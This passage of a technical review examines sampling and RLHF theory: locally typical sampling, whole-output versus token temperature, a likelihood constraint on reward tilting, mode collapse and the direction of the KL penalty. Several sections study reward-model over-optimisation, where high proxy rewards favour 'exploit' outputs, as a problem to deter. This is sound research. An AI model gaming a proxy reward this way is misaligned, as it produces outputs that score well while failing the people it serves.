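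Locally typical sampling addresses this by applying the criterion to each token. It computes the entropy of the next-token distribution, ranks the tokens by how close their surprisal is to that entropy, and keeps the closest ones until their total probability reaches a chosen share. Suppose five possible next tokens have probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The entropy is 1.47 nats, and the two tokens with probability 0.2 are closest to it, at 1.61 nats. With a share of 30%, locally typical sampling keeps those two and drops the rest, including the most likely token. Nucleus sampling with the same share keeps only the most likely token.

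*Advancing Decoding Strategies* (2025) describes this idea as a band with separate limits for tokens that are too predictable and tokens that are too surprising. But the method doesn't always reject likely tokens. When one token has nearly all the probability, the entropy is close to zero, so that token is the typical choice.

Part of the motivation comes from human-written text for three generation tasks, where Meister and colleagues found that the gap between a word's surprisal and the model's entropy at that point clustered around zero. The benefits for generated stories were modest. With a fine-tuned GPT-2 model, locally typical sampling had a repetition score of 0.30 to 0.31, compared with 0.35 for top-k sampling and 0.28 for human text. Average human ratings of the sampling methods all fell between 4.09 and 4.15, with standard errors of 0.02. These tests had no proxy reward, so they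 don't show whether a two-sided band would deter exploits.

### Several prompts and a second model

A single floor on the log-probability averaged over all prompts gives every prompt the same temperature, but that temperature affects some prompts more than others. At a fixed λ, the average log-probability for a prompt rises with γ at a rate equal to the variance of log p among its outputs. A request for a story usually has much more variance than a question with a one-word answer, so story prompts account for most of the increase. Their increase can also be enough to meet the floor while the outputs for other prompts remain unlikely.

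Separate floors, each with its own multiplier, prevent this compensation, but they need to vary by prompt. A floor of −5 nats might never bind on the one-word answer but be impossible to meet for the story, if even the most likely story has a log-probability of −40 nats. One option is to set each floor a fixed distance below the reference model's average log-probability for that prompt.

The developer could also measure likelihood with a second language model, m, while still penalising divergence from p. The quantity f is then log m(y), and the solution is a product of models:

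π(y) = p(y) · m(y)^γ · exp(λr(y)) / C

This variant is equivalent to a temperature change if m is the reference model or a tempered copy of it. Otherwise, it can penalise an output that is likely under p. Suppose m gives the four replies probabilities of 0.50, 0.45, 0.04 and 0.01. At λ = γ = 1, the two exploits have a combined probability of 11%, compared with 25% when p is used in place of m. This reduction depends entirely on m giving the fluent exploit a low probability.

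Wang and colleagues' maths experiment used this kind of product, with powers of four language models' likelihoods. When Gemma-3-1B generated the candidates, calibration gave a weight of 33.9 to Phi-3.5-mini, the most accurate of the four, and a weight close to zero to Gemma itself. Phi's likelihood was much more useful there than that of Gemma, the reference model.

They also use a simplified setting to show why a second model adds little if it tends to make the same errors as the reference model. Each model scores two possible answers, with normally distributed errors. If each model alone picks the right answer 69% of the time, adding the scores of four models with independent errors raises accuracy to 84%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, accuracy cannot exceed 76%, however many models are used.

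### Whole-output temperature and token temperature

Applying a temperature to whole outputs, as in the basic result, gives a different distribution from applying it token by token, as in ordinary text generation. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) shows this with a small example in which each output has two tokens. The first token is `a` with probability 0.6 and `b` with probability 0.4. After `a`, the second token is `a` with probability 0.9. After `b`, both tokens are equally likely. The table compares the two methods at temperature 0.5 (an exponent of 2).

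| Output | Reference model | Whole-output temperature 0.5 | Token temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.54 | 0.777 | 0.684 |
| ab | 0.06 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| ba | 0.20 | 0.107 | 0.154 |
| bb | 0.20 | 0.107 | 0.154 |
| Any output starting with b | 0.40 | 0.213 | 0.308 |

Token temperature squares the first-token probabilities, 0.6 and 0.4, and rescales them. Whole-output temperature squares the probability of each complete output, so the weight of a first token is the sum of the squared probabilities of all outputs that begin with it. For a, that is 0.36 × (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.295. For b, it is 0.16 × (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.080. Token temperature omits the factors in brackets, 0.82 and 0.50, which measure how concentrated the continuations are.

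Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove the general point by comparing these two weights, one a sum of powers and the other a power of a sum. *Power-SMC* (2026) attributes the difference to normalisation, which happens at every step with token temperature but only once, over complete outputs, with the power distribution.

Token temperature can change which complete outputs are most likely. In *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling*, Shih, Sadigh and Ermon (2023) consider a model choosing between "tap cabinet", "tap door" and "close door", each with probability 0.3, with the remaining 0.1 going to irrelevant answers. Two of the three start with "tap", so that first word has probability 0.6. The probability of "close door" therefore approaches zero as the token temperature does, whereas each of the three approaches one third if the whole-output temperature is lowered instead. If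 "close door" had started at 0.32 and the other two at 0.29 each, it would have been the most likely of the three under the reference model and the least likely at a token temperature of 0.5.

Lowering the token temperature doesn't always reduce the spread of outputs either. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, give a counterexample with two binary tokens. The first is 1 with probability 0.51. If it is 0, the second is 1 with probability 0.01, and if it is 1, the second is 1 with probability 0.51. The entropy works out as follows, in nats:

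| Temperature | Applied to whole outputs | Applied to tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 1.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 1.08 |

A low token temperature makes a first token of 1 more common, and the second token is then nearly a coin flip. A low whole-output temperature concentrates probability on 00, the most likely pair. Whole-output temperature also has two guarantees that token temperature lacks. Mattei and Loureiro prove that entropy never rises as the whole-output temperature falls. They also show that, under mild conditions, the tempered model is the closest distribution to the original in KL divergence among those with the same entropy.

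Training with the plain KL penalty and then lowering the decoding temperature does not impose the likelihood constraint. Lowering the temperature sharpens each next-token distribution rather than the distribution over whole responses, and because this happens after training, it strengthens the effect of the reward as well as that of the reference model.

Like the tilt itself, a whole-output temperature requires an approximation in practice. For temperature T, Shih and colleagues fine-tune a model on texts weighted by p^(1/T − 1), the same factor p^γ that the likelihood constraint adds. They clip large weights and can limit how many later tokens count, to keep the weights manageable. On a multiple-choice analogy task, this improved GPT-2's accuracy by 10% over token temperature. Karan and Du avoid training by using a sampler that repeatedly picks a position in a draft, rewrites everything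 after it, and accepts or rejects the new version according to its probability under the power distribution.

This procedure converges to p^τ if it runs long enough, but for long texts that can take an impractical number of steps. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) reports that samplers of this kind do not accurately reproduce the power distribution with realistic amounts of computation. An experiment meant to test a whole-output exponent of τ may therefore test some other distribution.

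## The case that the constraint deters reward-model exploits

An exploit becomes more likely under reward tilting because its proxy reward is high. The argument for the likelihood constraint is that it makes unusual outputs need more reward to gain the same probability. To see how much more, compare two outputs, y₁ and y₂. The normalising constant cancels from the ratio of their probabilities, which leaves:

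log(π(y₁)/π(y₂)) = τ · (log p(y₁) − log p(y₂)) + λ · (r(y₁) − r(y₂))

If y₁ has one more nat of surprisal than y₂, it needs τ/λ more units of proxy reward to be equally likely. Doubling τ at a fixed λ doubles the extra reward needed.

In the four-reply example, the garbled exploit has 4.6 nats more surprisal than the fluent exploit and 3 more units of proxy reward. At τ = λ = 1, it would need a reward advantage of 4.6 units to be as likely as the fluent exploit, so it is about 5 times less likely. At τ = 2, with λ still at 1, it would need an advantage of 9.2 units, so it is about 490 times less likely.

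These amounts are larger for longer text. Suppose an exploit adds 0.1 nats of surprisal per token under the reference model to a 200-token answer, or 20 nats in total. At λ = 10, it has to raise the proxy reward by 2 units to break even when τ = 1, and by 4 units when τ = 2.

In effect, the constraint subtracts (γ/λ) · s(y) from the proxy reward, where s(y) is the surprisal of y. Researchers in reinforcement learning use "pessimism" to mean subtracting an uncertainty estimate from an estimated reward. The constraint is a kind of pessimism that uses surprisal as the uncertainty estimate, so it makes sense only if reward models overrate unlikely outputs more than likely ones.

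### Why reward models may err on unlikely outputs

A reward model is usually trained on comparisons of outputs from the reference model or similar models. These outputs include many ordinary answers and few strange ones, so the reward model's scores for strange answers are extrapolations. Liu, Lu and colleagues attribute over-optimisation to this gap in coverage in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024). The extrapolated scores can be too high or too low, and optimisation favours the outputs whose scores are too high.

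The proxy's error on an output can be larger when the output's surprisal is higher. If the proxy's average absolute error under p is ε, its error on a single output y can't exceed ε/p(y), which equals ε · exp(s(y)). With ε = 0.3 in the four-reply example, the error is at most 0.5 on the plain reply, 1 on the good reply, 3 on the fluent exploit and 300 on the garbled exploit. The proxy might still be accurate on the garbled exploit, but good average accuracy doesn't guarantee it. In long text, each output is so improbable that the bound is only useful for large groups of outputs.

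Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, state the intuition that outputs that are unlikely under the reference model are more prone to reward hacking. They assume that the proxy and the true reward usually rank two outputs from the reference model the same way. Let ε now be their average rate of disagreement. Best-of-N can raise the probability of an output by at most a factor of N, so the disagreement on its outputs is at most about Nε. The resulting bound on how far best-of-N falls short of a better model has one term that grows with N because of reward hacking and another that shrinks with N because more samples make good outputs easier to find.

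Sriraman and Block's regularised variant penalises π(y)/p(y) for exceeding a cap, M. The solution is to sample from the reference model but keep only outputs whose proxy rewards are in the top 1/M, which in practice means drawing N outputs and choosing at random among the best N/M. Up to a constant factor, the shortfall is at most Mε + 1/N, plus a term for how far the better model exceeds the cap, so drawing more samples never worsens the bound. They also prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is close to optimal for this measure, so the main advantage of their variant is that a large N is safe.

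In the four-reply example, the two exploits make up exactly the top tenth of outputs by proxy reward. With M = 10, the variant returns the fluent exploit 99% of the time and the garbled exploit 1% of the time, whereas best-of-N with N = 1,000 would return the garbled exploit 63% of the time. The cap prevents a huge increase in the probability of a rare output, but it does not deter the fluent exploit. The theorem supports staying close to the reference model. Because the cap limits the ratio of π to p rather than surprisal, the case for an additional penalty on surprisal still rests on the intuition.

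There is more direct evidence that penalising unusual outputs can help. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) trained a small network to predict a reward model's internal features on a language model's own answers to grade-school maths questions. The network's error on a new answer indicates how much that answer differs from the training answers. They subtracted a multiple of this error from the proxy reward before applying best-of-N.

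The deduction raised accuracy on the maths questions at N = 512 from 71.5% to 81.1%. Without it, accuracy had peaked at 79.3% at a smaller N. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks unlike the training questions, the deduction raised accuracy at N = 512 from 1.7% to 11.0%, but ignoring the reward and choosing the least unusual answer did better, at 22.1%. Typical answers were more often correct, so part of the benefit may come from favouring them rather than from correcting the proxy's errors.

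Accuracy also depended on how unusualness was measured. In one comparison on the maths questions at N = 512, Yu and colleagues reached at most 74.9% by predicting the features of a random network, compared with 81.0% for the reward model's features. Neither measure is surprisal, so these results support the coverage argument more than this particular constraint. Yu and colleagues also criticise penalties on the whole distribution for treating unusual outputs alike, whether or not the reward model overrates them. Penalising surprisal has a similar weakness, since a brilliant but unexpected answer receives the same penalty as gibberish with the same log-probability.

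### Robustness to errors in the reward

The KL penalty already protects against some reward errors. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, show that the penalised objective equals the lowest average reward that an imaginary adversary could impose. The adversary subtracts an amount Δ(y) from the reward of each output, and a negative Δ(y) raises the reward:

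E_π[r] − (1/λ) · KL(π‖p) = min over Δ of E_π[r − Δ], subject to Σ p(y) · exp(λΔ(y)) ≤ 1

To prove this, take any Δ that meets the condition and let S be the sum on its left side. Then w(y) = p(y) · exp(λΔ(y))/S is a probability distribution, and:

KL(π‖w) = KL(π‖p) − λE_π[Δ] + log S

The left side can't be negative and log S can't be positive, so E_π[Δ] is at most KL(π‖p)/λ. The adversary reaches this maximum with Δ(y) = (1/λ) · log(π(y)/p(y)).

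The tilted reference model maximises the penalised objective, so it has the highest worst-case average reward. If the true reward is r − Δ for some Δ that the condition allows, the model's average true reward is at least the value of the objective. In the four-reply example at λ = 1, that value is 1.34. The worst allowed Δ lowers the garbled exploit's reward by 4.66 and the fluent exploit's by 1.66, and raises the good reply's by 0.34 and the plain reply's by 1.34. All four replies then have a reward of 1.34, so changing their probabilities cannot raise the average.

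The condition weights each output by p(y), so a large subtraction from a rare output's reward adds little to the sum that the condition limits to 1. No single term can exceed that limit, so p(y) · exp(λΔ(y)) ≤ 1, and the largest overestimate the set can include for output y is s(y)/λ. This bound applies to each output separately, and reaching it for one output would require the adversary to raise all the other rewards without limit.

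Replacing p with the tempered reference model, p^τ/C_τ, in the adversary's condition gives:

Σ p(y)^τ · exp(λΔ(y)) ≤ C_τ

The ceiling for output y becomes (τ · s(y) + log C_τ)/λ. For τ > 1, the ceiling rises if s(y) is above −log C_τ/(τ − 1) and falls if s(y) is below it. In the example, this threshold is 0.78 nats at τ = 2, and only the plain reply is below it.

| Reply | Surprisal | Ceiling at τ = 1, λ = 1 | Ceiling at τ = 2, λ = 1 | Ceiling at τ = 1, λ = 0.376 |
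|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 1.36 |
| Good | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.63 | 3.20 |
| Fluent exploit | 2.31 | 2.31 | 3.85 | 6.15 |
| Garbled exploit | 6.91 | 6.91 | 13.04 | 18.37 |

At a fixed λ, then, the constraint protects against larger overestimates on rare outputs but only smaller ones on common outputs. This helps if reward errors grow with surprisal, but hurts if the reward model overrates something ordinary, such as the formatting preferences that Yu and colleagues mention. In the example, the guaranteed average also falls from 1.34 to 0.56, because the new set allows a different, more damaging worst case.

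This argument depends on the real errors lying within the set. Ichihara and colleagues, who applied the result of Brekelmans and colleagues to language models, did not check whether they do. Their KL-regularised sampler performed poorly, and they suggest that the errors may have exceeded the theoretical limits. They also say the penalty may not help when the reference model's likelihoods correlate only weakly with the reward.

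### How a supervised loss differs

Another proposed remedy for over-optimisation is to add a supervised loss on a dataset of human-preferred answers. Minimising this loss raises the trained model's average log-probability, log π(y), on those answers. The likelihood constraint instead concerns the reference model's average log-probability, log p(y), on the trained model's own outputs.

Liu and colleagues add the supervised loss to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They derive the combination from a different robust problem, in which the adversary chooses a reward function by trading off a good fit to the comparisons against a low reward for the trained model.

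An example with three possible answers, a, b and c, illustrates the benefit. Their true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. The dataset contains a single comparison, in which a beats b. The DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever b has zero probability and a does not, so a model that answers c half the time can still minimize the loss. Adding a reward for log π(a) moves all the probability to a.

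A likelihood floor would act differently here. Requiring an average log p of at least −1 would limit c's probability to about 13%, but it would not distinguish a from b, because they are equally likely under p. If people had preferred c to a, the supervised loss would raise c's probability, while the likelihood constraint would still penalize c for its 1.5 extra nats of surprisal.

Liu and colleagues note that the supervised loss can also use the initial model's own responses. The loss then encourages the trained model to keep giving probability to typical outputs of p, but it still doesn't measure how likely the trained model's outputs are under p. It also doesn't act as a temperature change, because the derivative of the supervised term with respect to π(y) is y's share of the dataset divided by π(y), which is not a multiple of log p(y).

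### Why not just lower the reward strength?

A developer worried about exploits could lower λ instead of adding the constraint. A reply needs τ/λ more units of proxy reward to offset each nat of lower reference log-likelihood, and a smaller λ raises that requirement. In the four-reply example, the plain tilt at λ = 0.376 has the same average proxy reward as the tempered solution at τ = 2 and λ = 1, but it requires 2.66 units per nat instead of 2. It also allows larger overestimates on all four replies, as the last column of the table shows. The smaller λ is the better deterrent by both measures.

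A smaller λ cannot, however, change the odds between two outputs with the same proxy reward, because the formula then distinguishes them only by their likelihood under the reference model. Suppose a sensible answer with probability 0.099 and a gibberish answer with probability 0.001 both score 3. The plain tilt keeps the odds at 99 to 1 for every λ, whereas setting τ = 2 raises them to 9,801 to 1.

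Lowering λ also can't make the highest-scoring output rarer than it was under the reference model. Under the plain tilt, π(y)/p(y) is exp(λr(y)) divided by its average under p, and this ratio is never below 1 for the output with the highest reward. The garbled exploit's probability therefore stays at or above its original 0.1% at any nonnegative λ. At τ = 2 and λ = 1, its probability is only half the original, even though the average proxy reward is still higher than the reference model's. This reduction could matter a great deal if the rare output is harmful, but the fluent exploit's probability doesn't fall in this way.

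Wang and colleagues measured what the extra parameter adds when the proxy is unreliable. They gave a vision-language model multiple-choice science questions and paired it with a synthetic proxy reward whose accuracy they could vary. With τ fixed at 1 and negative λ ruled out, calibration set λ to zero when the proxy's accuracy was 40% or lower. This reduced the method to sampling from the reference model, which was 63.4% accurate. Letting τ grow without limit, still with no reward, amounts to always choosing the model's most likely answer, which was correct 66.1% of the time.

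With both weights calibrated freely, the best exponent was close to zero for a highly accurate proxy and larger for a moderately accurate one. This fits the idea that a less trustworthy reward calls for more weight on the reference model. But the gain from 63.4% to 66.1% occurred with λ = 0, where the proxy had no influence, so there were no exploits to deter.

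## The case that it mainly sharpens the reference model

The constraint makes gibberish rarer relative to a sensible answer with the same proxy reward because it raises the ratio of their probabilities under the reference model to the power τ. It does this to every pair of outputs with equal proxy reward, even when neither is an exploit. When τ is above 1, the constraint therefore favours whichever output the reference model already produces more often.

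Many requests have a large number of acceptable answers and few exploits. There are thousands of decent jokes about coffee, for example, and a reward model may score most of them about the same. If so, the constraint mostly affects the choice among acceptable answers, where it only concentrates the output on the ones most likely under the reference model.

### One answer, many wordings

The exponent applies to the probabilities of exact texts, but people care about a text's meaning. Suppose a good answer has 1,000 possible wordings, each with probability 0.0005 under the reference model, for a total of 0.5. A stock reply has one wording with probability 0.05. Suppose also that all these outputs have the same proxy reward. The reference model produces the good answer 10 times as often as the stock reply, and so does the plain tilt at any λ.

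At τ = 2, each wording of the good answer has a weight of 0.0005², and the 1,000 of them add up to 0.00025. The stock reply has a weight of 0.05², or 0.0025, so the odds change from 10 to 1 for the good answer to 10 to 1 against it.

In general, if n equally likely wordings share a total probability P, their combined weight after sharpening is:

n · (P/n)^τ = P^τ · n^(−γ)

The factor n^(−γ) penalizes an answer for having many wordings. An answer with ten places where either of two phrases would do has 1,024 wordings, and one with twenty has about a million. The table gives the odds of the good answer against the stock reply when the good answer's total probability is fixed at 0.5.

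| Reference exponent, τ | 1 wording | 1,000 wordings | 1,000,000 wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 1.1 | 13 to 1 | 6.3 to 1 | 3.2 to 1 |
| 1.2 | 16 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 1.5 | 32 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 32 |
| 2 | 100 to 1 | 1 to 10 | 1 to 10,000 |

With a million wordings, an exponent of 1.2 is enough to cancel the good answer's advantage. Long answers can usually be worded in more ways than short ones, so even a mild-looking exponent can change which answer a model gives.

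The reward can prevent the reversal if it is higher for the good answer than for the stock reply. At τ = 2 and with 1,000 wordings, the good answer regains even odds once its reward advantage times λ reaches log 10, or 2.3 nats. At λ = 10, this requires an advantage of only 0.23 units of proxy reward. The example is therefore most worrying when the stock reply is bland but not bad, since a reward model may then score it as highly as the good answer.

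Sharpening can also help. If an exploit can be worded 1,000 ways and the good answer only one way, sharpening suppresses the exploit. The penalty depends on how many ways an answer can be worded, which has no fixed relation to its quality.

### A taste for familiar text in preference data

The reward may already contain a likelihood term before any developer adds a constraint. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that the people who compare outputs tend to prefer familiar text even when it is no better. They draw on psychological research which found that people like what they have encountered before and more readily believe statements that are easy to process. They call this tendency typicality bias and model the learned reward as:

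r(y) = r_true(y) + α · log p(y)

plus a noise term that depends only on the prompt and so cancels. Here α measures the strength of the bias. Substituting this reward into the tilted reference model gives:

π(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + λα) · exp(λ · r_true(y))

Training the plain KL-penalised objective on biased preferences gives the same solution as applying a likelihood constraint with γ = λα to the true reward. Where many answers have the same true reward, the bias breaks the tie and moves the model towards the reference model's most likely answer. A weaker KL penalty makes this worse because it increases λ, which multiplies α.

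If the developer adds a likelihood term with its own multiplier γ, the exponent becomes 1 + λα + γ. With α = 0.1 and λ = 10, the exponent is 2 without this term, and γ = 1 raises it to 3. In the paraphrase example, the odds against the good answer rise from 10:1 under the reference model to 1,000:1.

A floor on average log-probability makes γ depend on the bias instead of being fixed. The bias already raises the average towards the floor, so γ only has to supply the part of the required exponent that λα does not. If the bias is strong enough, the floor never binds and γ is zero.

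To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset that rates each response's correctness and overall helpfulness separately. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. They fitted a logistic regression to predict which response had the higher helpfulness rating from the difference in log-likelihood under a base model, which is trained only to predict text. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM-4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. A one-standard-deviation increase in the log-likelihood difference multiplied the odds of the higher helpfulness rating by 1.42 to 1.47. When they used all 28,283 pairs and added the difference in correctness as a predictor, the estimates were 0.46 and 0.49.

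The regression behind these values used average log-likelihood per token, but the formula for the exponent uses the log-probability of the whole output. The exponent for an output of |y| tokens is therefore 1 + λα/|y|, as with a per-token constraint. At λ = 10 and α = 0.57, a 200-token answer has an exponent of 1.03. Mistakenly applying 0.57 to whole outputs would give 6.7. An exponent of 2 on a 200-token answer would require a λ of about 350. The measured bias is clearly above zero, but it implies only slight sharpening of long answers unless the reward strength is very high.

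Two correct answers can also differ in quality. One may be clearer or more complete, and if clear answers tend to be likely text, the regression attributes their advantage to typicality.

Zhang and colleagues ran a broader check on four preference datasets, using five base models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They sampled 2,500 pairs from each dataset and counted how often the preferred response was more likely under the base model. The rate ranged from 51.6% to 61.7%, compared with 50% by chance. The check did not control for correctness, so some of the excess may reflect real quality. In one of the datasets, GPT-4 made the preference judgements.

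### Diversity before and after preference training

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose a prompt called verbalized sampling, which asks a model for several responses with their probabilities, such as five jokes about coffee, instead of a single response. They measured diversity as one minus the average similarity between numerical representations of the responses' meanings, and averaged the results over several models.

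| Prompt | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request for one response | 11.4% | 22.2% | 30.0% |
| Request for a list | 18.3% | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Request for a list with probabilities | 21.9% | 34.7% | 62.5% |

Human raters also found the responses more varied. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), ratings for pairs of jokes rose from 1.83 with direct requests to 3.01 with verbalized sampling, and ratings for pairs of poems rose from 1.90 to 2.39. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged quality in the poem test to be comparable between the two methods.

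These results show that post-trained models can still produce varied text, but they do little to explain why direct requests don't elicit it. Asking for a list without probabilities achieved most of the gain for jokes, and a prompt that asks for five different jokes would help under almost any explanation of collapse.

Comparing training stages is more informative. The Tulu 3 models come with checkpoints from successive stages of training, starting from a 70-billion-parameter Llama base model. On the poem task, the base model's diversity was 45.4%. With direct requests, diversity was 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and 10.8% after preference training with DPO. So 24.6 of the 34.6 points were lost before preference training began, and typicality bias in preference data can't explain that part of the loss. DPO then removed about half of the remaining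 diversity.

### How good is the most likely text?

Sharpening is more of a concern because a model's most likely outputs are not always its best. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, searched exhaustively for the most likely German translation of English sentences under a neural translation model. For more than half of the sentences, it was the empty translation. The paraphrase example suggests that this happens partly because a real translation's probability is split among many wordings, while the empty translation has only one.

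*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman et al., 2020) reports a related problem in open-ended writing. Searching for high-probability continuations under GPT-2 often produced text that was bland or stuck in a loop, whereas human writing moved between likely and unlikely words.

Current chat models fail less dramatically. In an illustration by Zhang and colleagues, five direct requests for a coffee joke all returned the same one, in which the coffee files a police report because it got mugged. Three stories that had to begin "Without a goodbye" all continued with a woman named Elara vanishing and leaving her side of the bed cold. Each output is fluent and does what the prompt asks, so users notice the repetition only when they ask again or compare answers with someone else.

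Their temperature test supports the same conclusion. They generated poems with Gemini 2.5 Flash at token temperatures from 0.4 to 1.4, using direct requests, list requests and verbalized sampling. The quality scores were all within roughly one point of each other, at about 64, so lowering the temperature had little effect on quality. But this test varied token temperature on a model that had already been through post-training, and sampling at 0.4 is far from searching for the single most likely poem.

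On questions with one right answer, more likely responses can be better, as in the multiple-choice experiment by Wang and colleagues. The old findings therefore show that text with extremely high likelihood can be poor, but not that a modest exponent makes a modern model's text bad. The extreme case matters if a developer sets a strict likelihood floor or a large γ.

### Collapse from strong rewards

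Mode collapse after training is common, but much of it may not be caused by an exponent above 1. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that the ordinary tilted reference model can already be extremely concentrated. Suppose two outputs are equally likely under p and their rewards differ by 0.1. At λ = 1,000, a reward strength the paper describes as commonly used, the higher-reward output is e^100 times as likely as the other (more than 10^43 times). The tilted model favors it this strongly even if the 0.1 difference is noise in the reward model.

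They also trained a small distribution over 100 options to check when the preference between two good options switches. The more likely option had a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of −4.05, and the less likely one had a reward of 1.0 and a reference log-probability of −5.95. The formula predicts equal probabilities at λ = 1.90/0.25, or 7.6, and the learned preference switched between λ = 6.7 and λ = 10. With τ = 2, the switch would come at λ = 15.2. Raising the exponent moves this point, but one option is still more likely than the other on either side of it.

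At very high reward strengths, the exponent has little influence except between outputs with nearly equal rewards. At λ = 1,000, a reward difference of 0.01 offsets 10 nats of surprisal at τ = 1 and 5 nats at τ = 2.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested a remedy that works in the opposite direction to a likelihood constraint. They adjust the reward of every output above a reward threshold so that the reference probability cancels. In the exact solution, these outputs are then equally likely, as if the reference exponent were zero among them. All other outputs keep their ordinary tilt.

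In one experiment, Qwen3-1.7B was trained to answer creative questions using a learned reward model, then scored with a different reward model. Two ordinary training methods raised the second model's score from 1.17 to between 1.28 and 1.32. The adjusted reward raised it to 1.45 with the usual KL penalty and 1.60 with a reversed one. The original model gave 4.01 distinct kinds of answer, compared with about 3.9 after ordinary training, 4.14 with the adjusted reward and usual penalty, and 4.62 with the reversed penalty. With standard errors of about 0.25, only the last of these is a clear increase. Ordinary training did not cause much collapse by this measure, but the adjustment, which removes the advantage of likely answers among high-scoring ones, did not lower quality.

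### Collapse with tied rewards

Exact ties are common in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answers. A correct answer to a maths problem usually earns 1 and an incorrect one 0, so all correct answers have the same reward. The exponent should matter most in this setting, and several groups have observed collapse here without any likelihood term in the reward.

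In the simplest test, GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random and rewarded both answers equally if they were correctly formatted. Across several penalty strengths and random seeds, all but one of the runs with the ordinary objective ended with the model giving only one answer, in most cases 1, which the original model already favoured. With the adjusted reward, the model learned in many runs to produce 1 and 2 about equally often.

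When rewards are equal, the exact solution keeps the reference model's odds between answers 1 and 2. A run that gives only one answer is therefore more concentrated than that solution, unless the reference model almost never gave the other answer. An exponent above 1 would have the same effect, but this experiment had no such exponent.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) describes one way this can happen. With a 0-or-1 reward, as λ grows, the exact solution approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, the reference model with all incorrect outputs removed. Suppose three correct outputs have reference probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and two incorrect ones have 0.25 each. The filtered model gives the correct outputs 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, in the same proportions as before.

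A real network can't represent every distribution, so training may have to select among imperfect approximations. In Dymetman's example, one candidate is correct 93% of the time and nearly matches the filtered model's proportions. The other is correct 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output. Their KL divergences from the reference model are about 0.44 and 1.22 nats, so the narrow candidate scores higher on the objective once λ exceeds about 16, when its extra five points of correctness outweigh the loss of variety. This result comes from the strength of the reward and the limits of the network, not from sharpening.

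Likelihood can also enter through the training signal. In self-distillation, a model learns from a copy of itself that has seen a correct answer. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, prove that the exact solution to this training objective can widen the probability gap between two correct answers. The copy has more often seen the common kind of answer, and it gives more probability to answers that resemble the one it saw.

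They trained Qwen3-1.7B to find paths through graphs with several valid routes, and compared self-distillation with GRPO. GRPO is a standard method that samples a group of answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Self-distillation did well on a single attempt, but extra attempts solved few additional problems, and its paths were the least varied. It failed completely on a test that required routes that were harder to learn. Because both methods included a KL penalty, the comparison supports the part of the sharpening argument that says a training signal that depends on the model's existing probabilities can reduce variety more than ordinary reinforcement learning does.

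### The direction of the KL penalty

Another common explanation is the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence. The usual penalty, reverse KL or KL(π‖p), averages over the trained model's outputs. It penalises outputs that are unlikely under the reference model but has no separate term for outputs the trained model has stopped producing. Forward KL, KL(p‖π), averages over the reference model's outputs and becomes very large if the trained model drops any of them. *Beyond Mode Collapse* attributes GRPO's loss of variety to reverse KL and replaces it with an approximation to forward KL, and *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) calls the choice a neglected factor.

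The paraphrase example shows that reverse KL does not favour collapse when the model is free to represent any distribution. A model that spreads its outputs evenly over the 1,000 good wordings has a divergence of 0.69 nats from p, while one that only gives the stock reply has a divergence of 3.00 nats, so the varied model has the lower penalty. The likelihood term with γ = 1 adds each model's average surprisal to its penalty, which is 7.60 nats for the varied model and 3.00 for the other. The totals are 8.29 and 5.99, so the collapsed model now has the lower penalty. In this example, the likelihood constraint creates the preference for a single mode that people often attribute to reverse KL.

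GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the familiar contrast between forward and reverse KL holds for restricted families of distributions but not necessarily for flexible ones. With a forward KL penalty, the exact solution is proportional to p(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where Λ is a constant larger than any reward. Outputs with equal rewards again keep the same relative odds as under the reference model. In their experiments, ordinary training reduced variety with either penalty, and the strength of the reward mattered more than the choice of penalty.

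The direction of the KL penalty can still matter in practice, because training is imperfect. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model until just before its accuracy on competition problems began to fall, then continued with reverse KL penalties of different strengths. Penalties with λ of 10 or more only delayed the fall. At λ = 1, accuracy neither fell nor improved. Stronger penalties reduced reverse KL sharply and forward KL much more slowly, which is consistent with a model whose outputs stay within the reference model's range but no longer cover all of it.

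However, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared forward and reverse KL on maths with Qwen3-1.7B-Base and found that reverse KL worked better. It suggests that forward KL kept entropy higher than was useful. Less variety apparently helped in this test, so results like this one can be a starting point for arguing that sharpening is useful.

### Collapse during training

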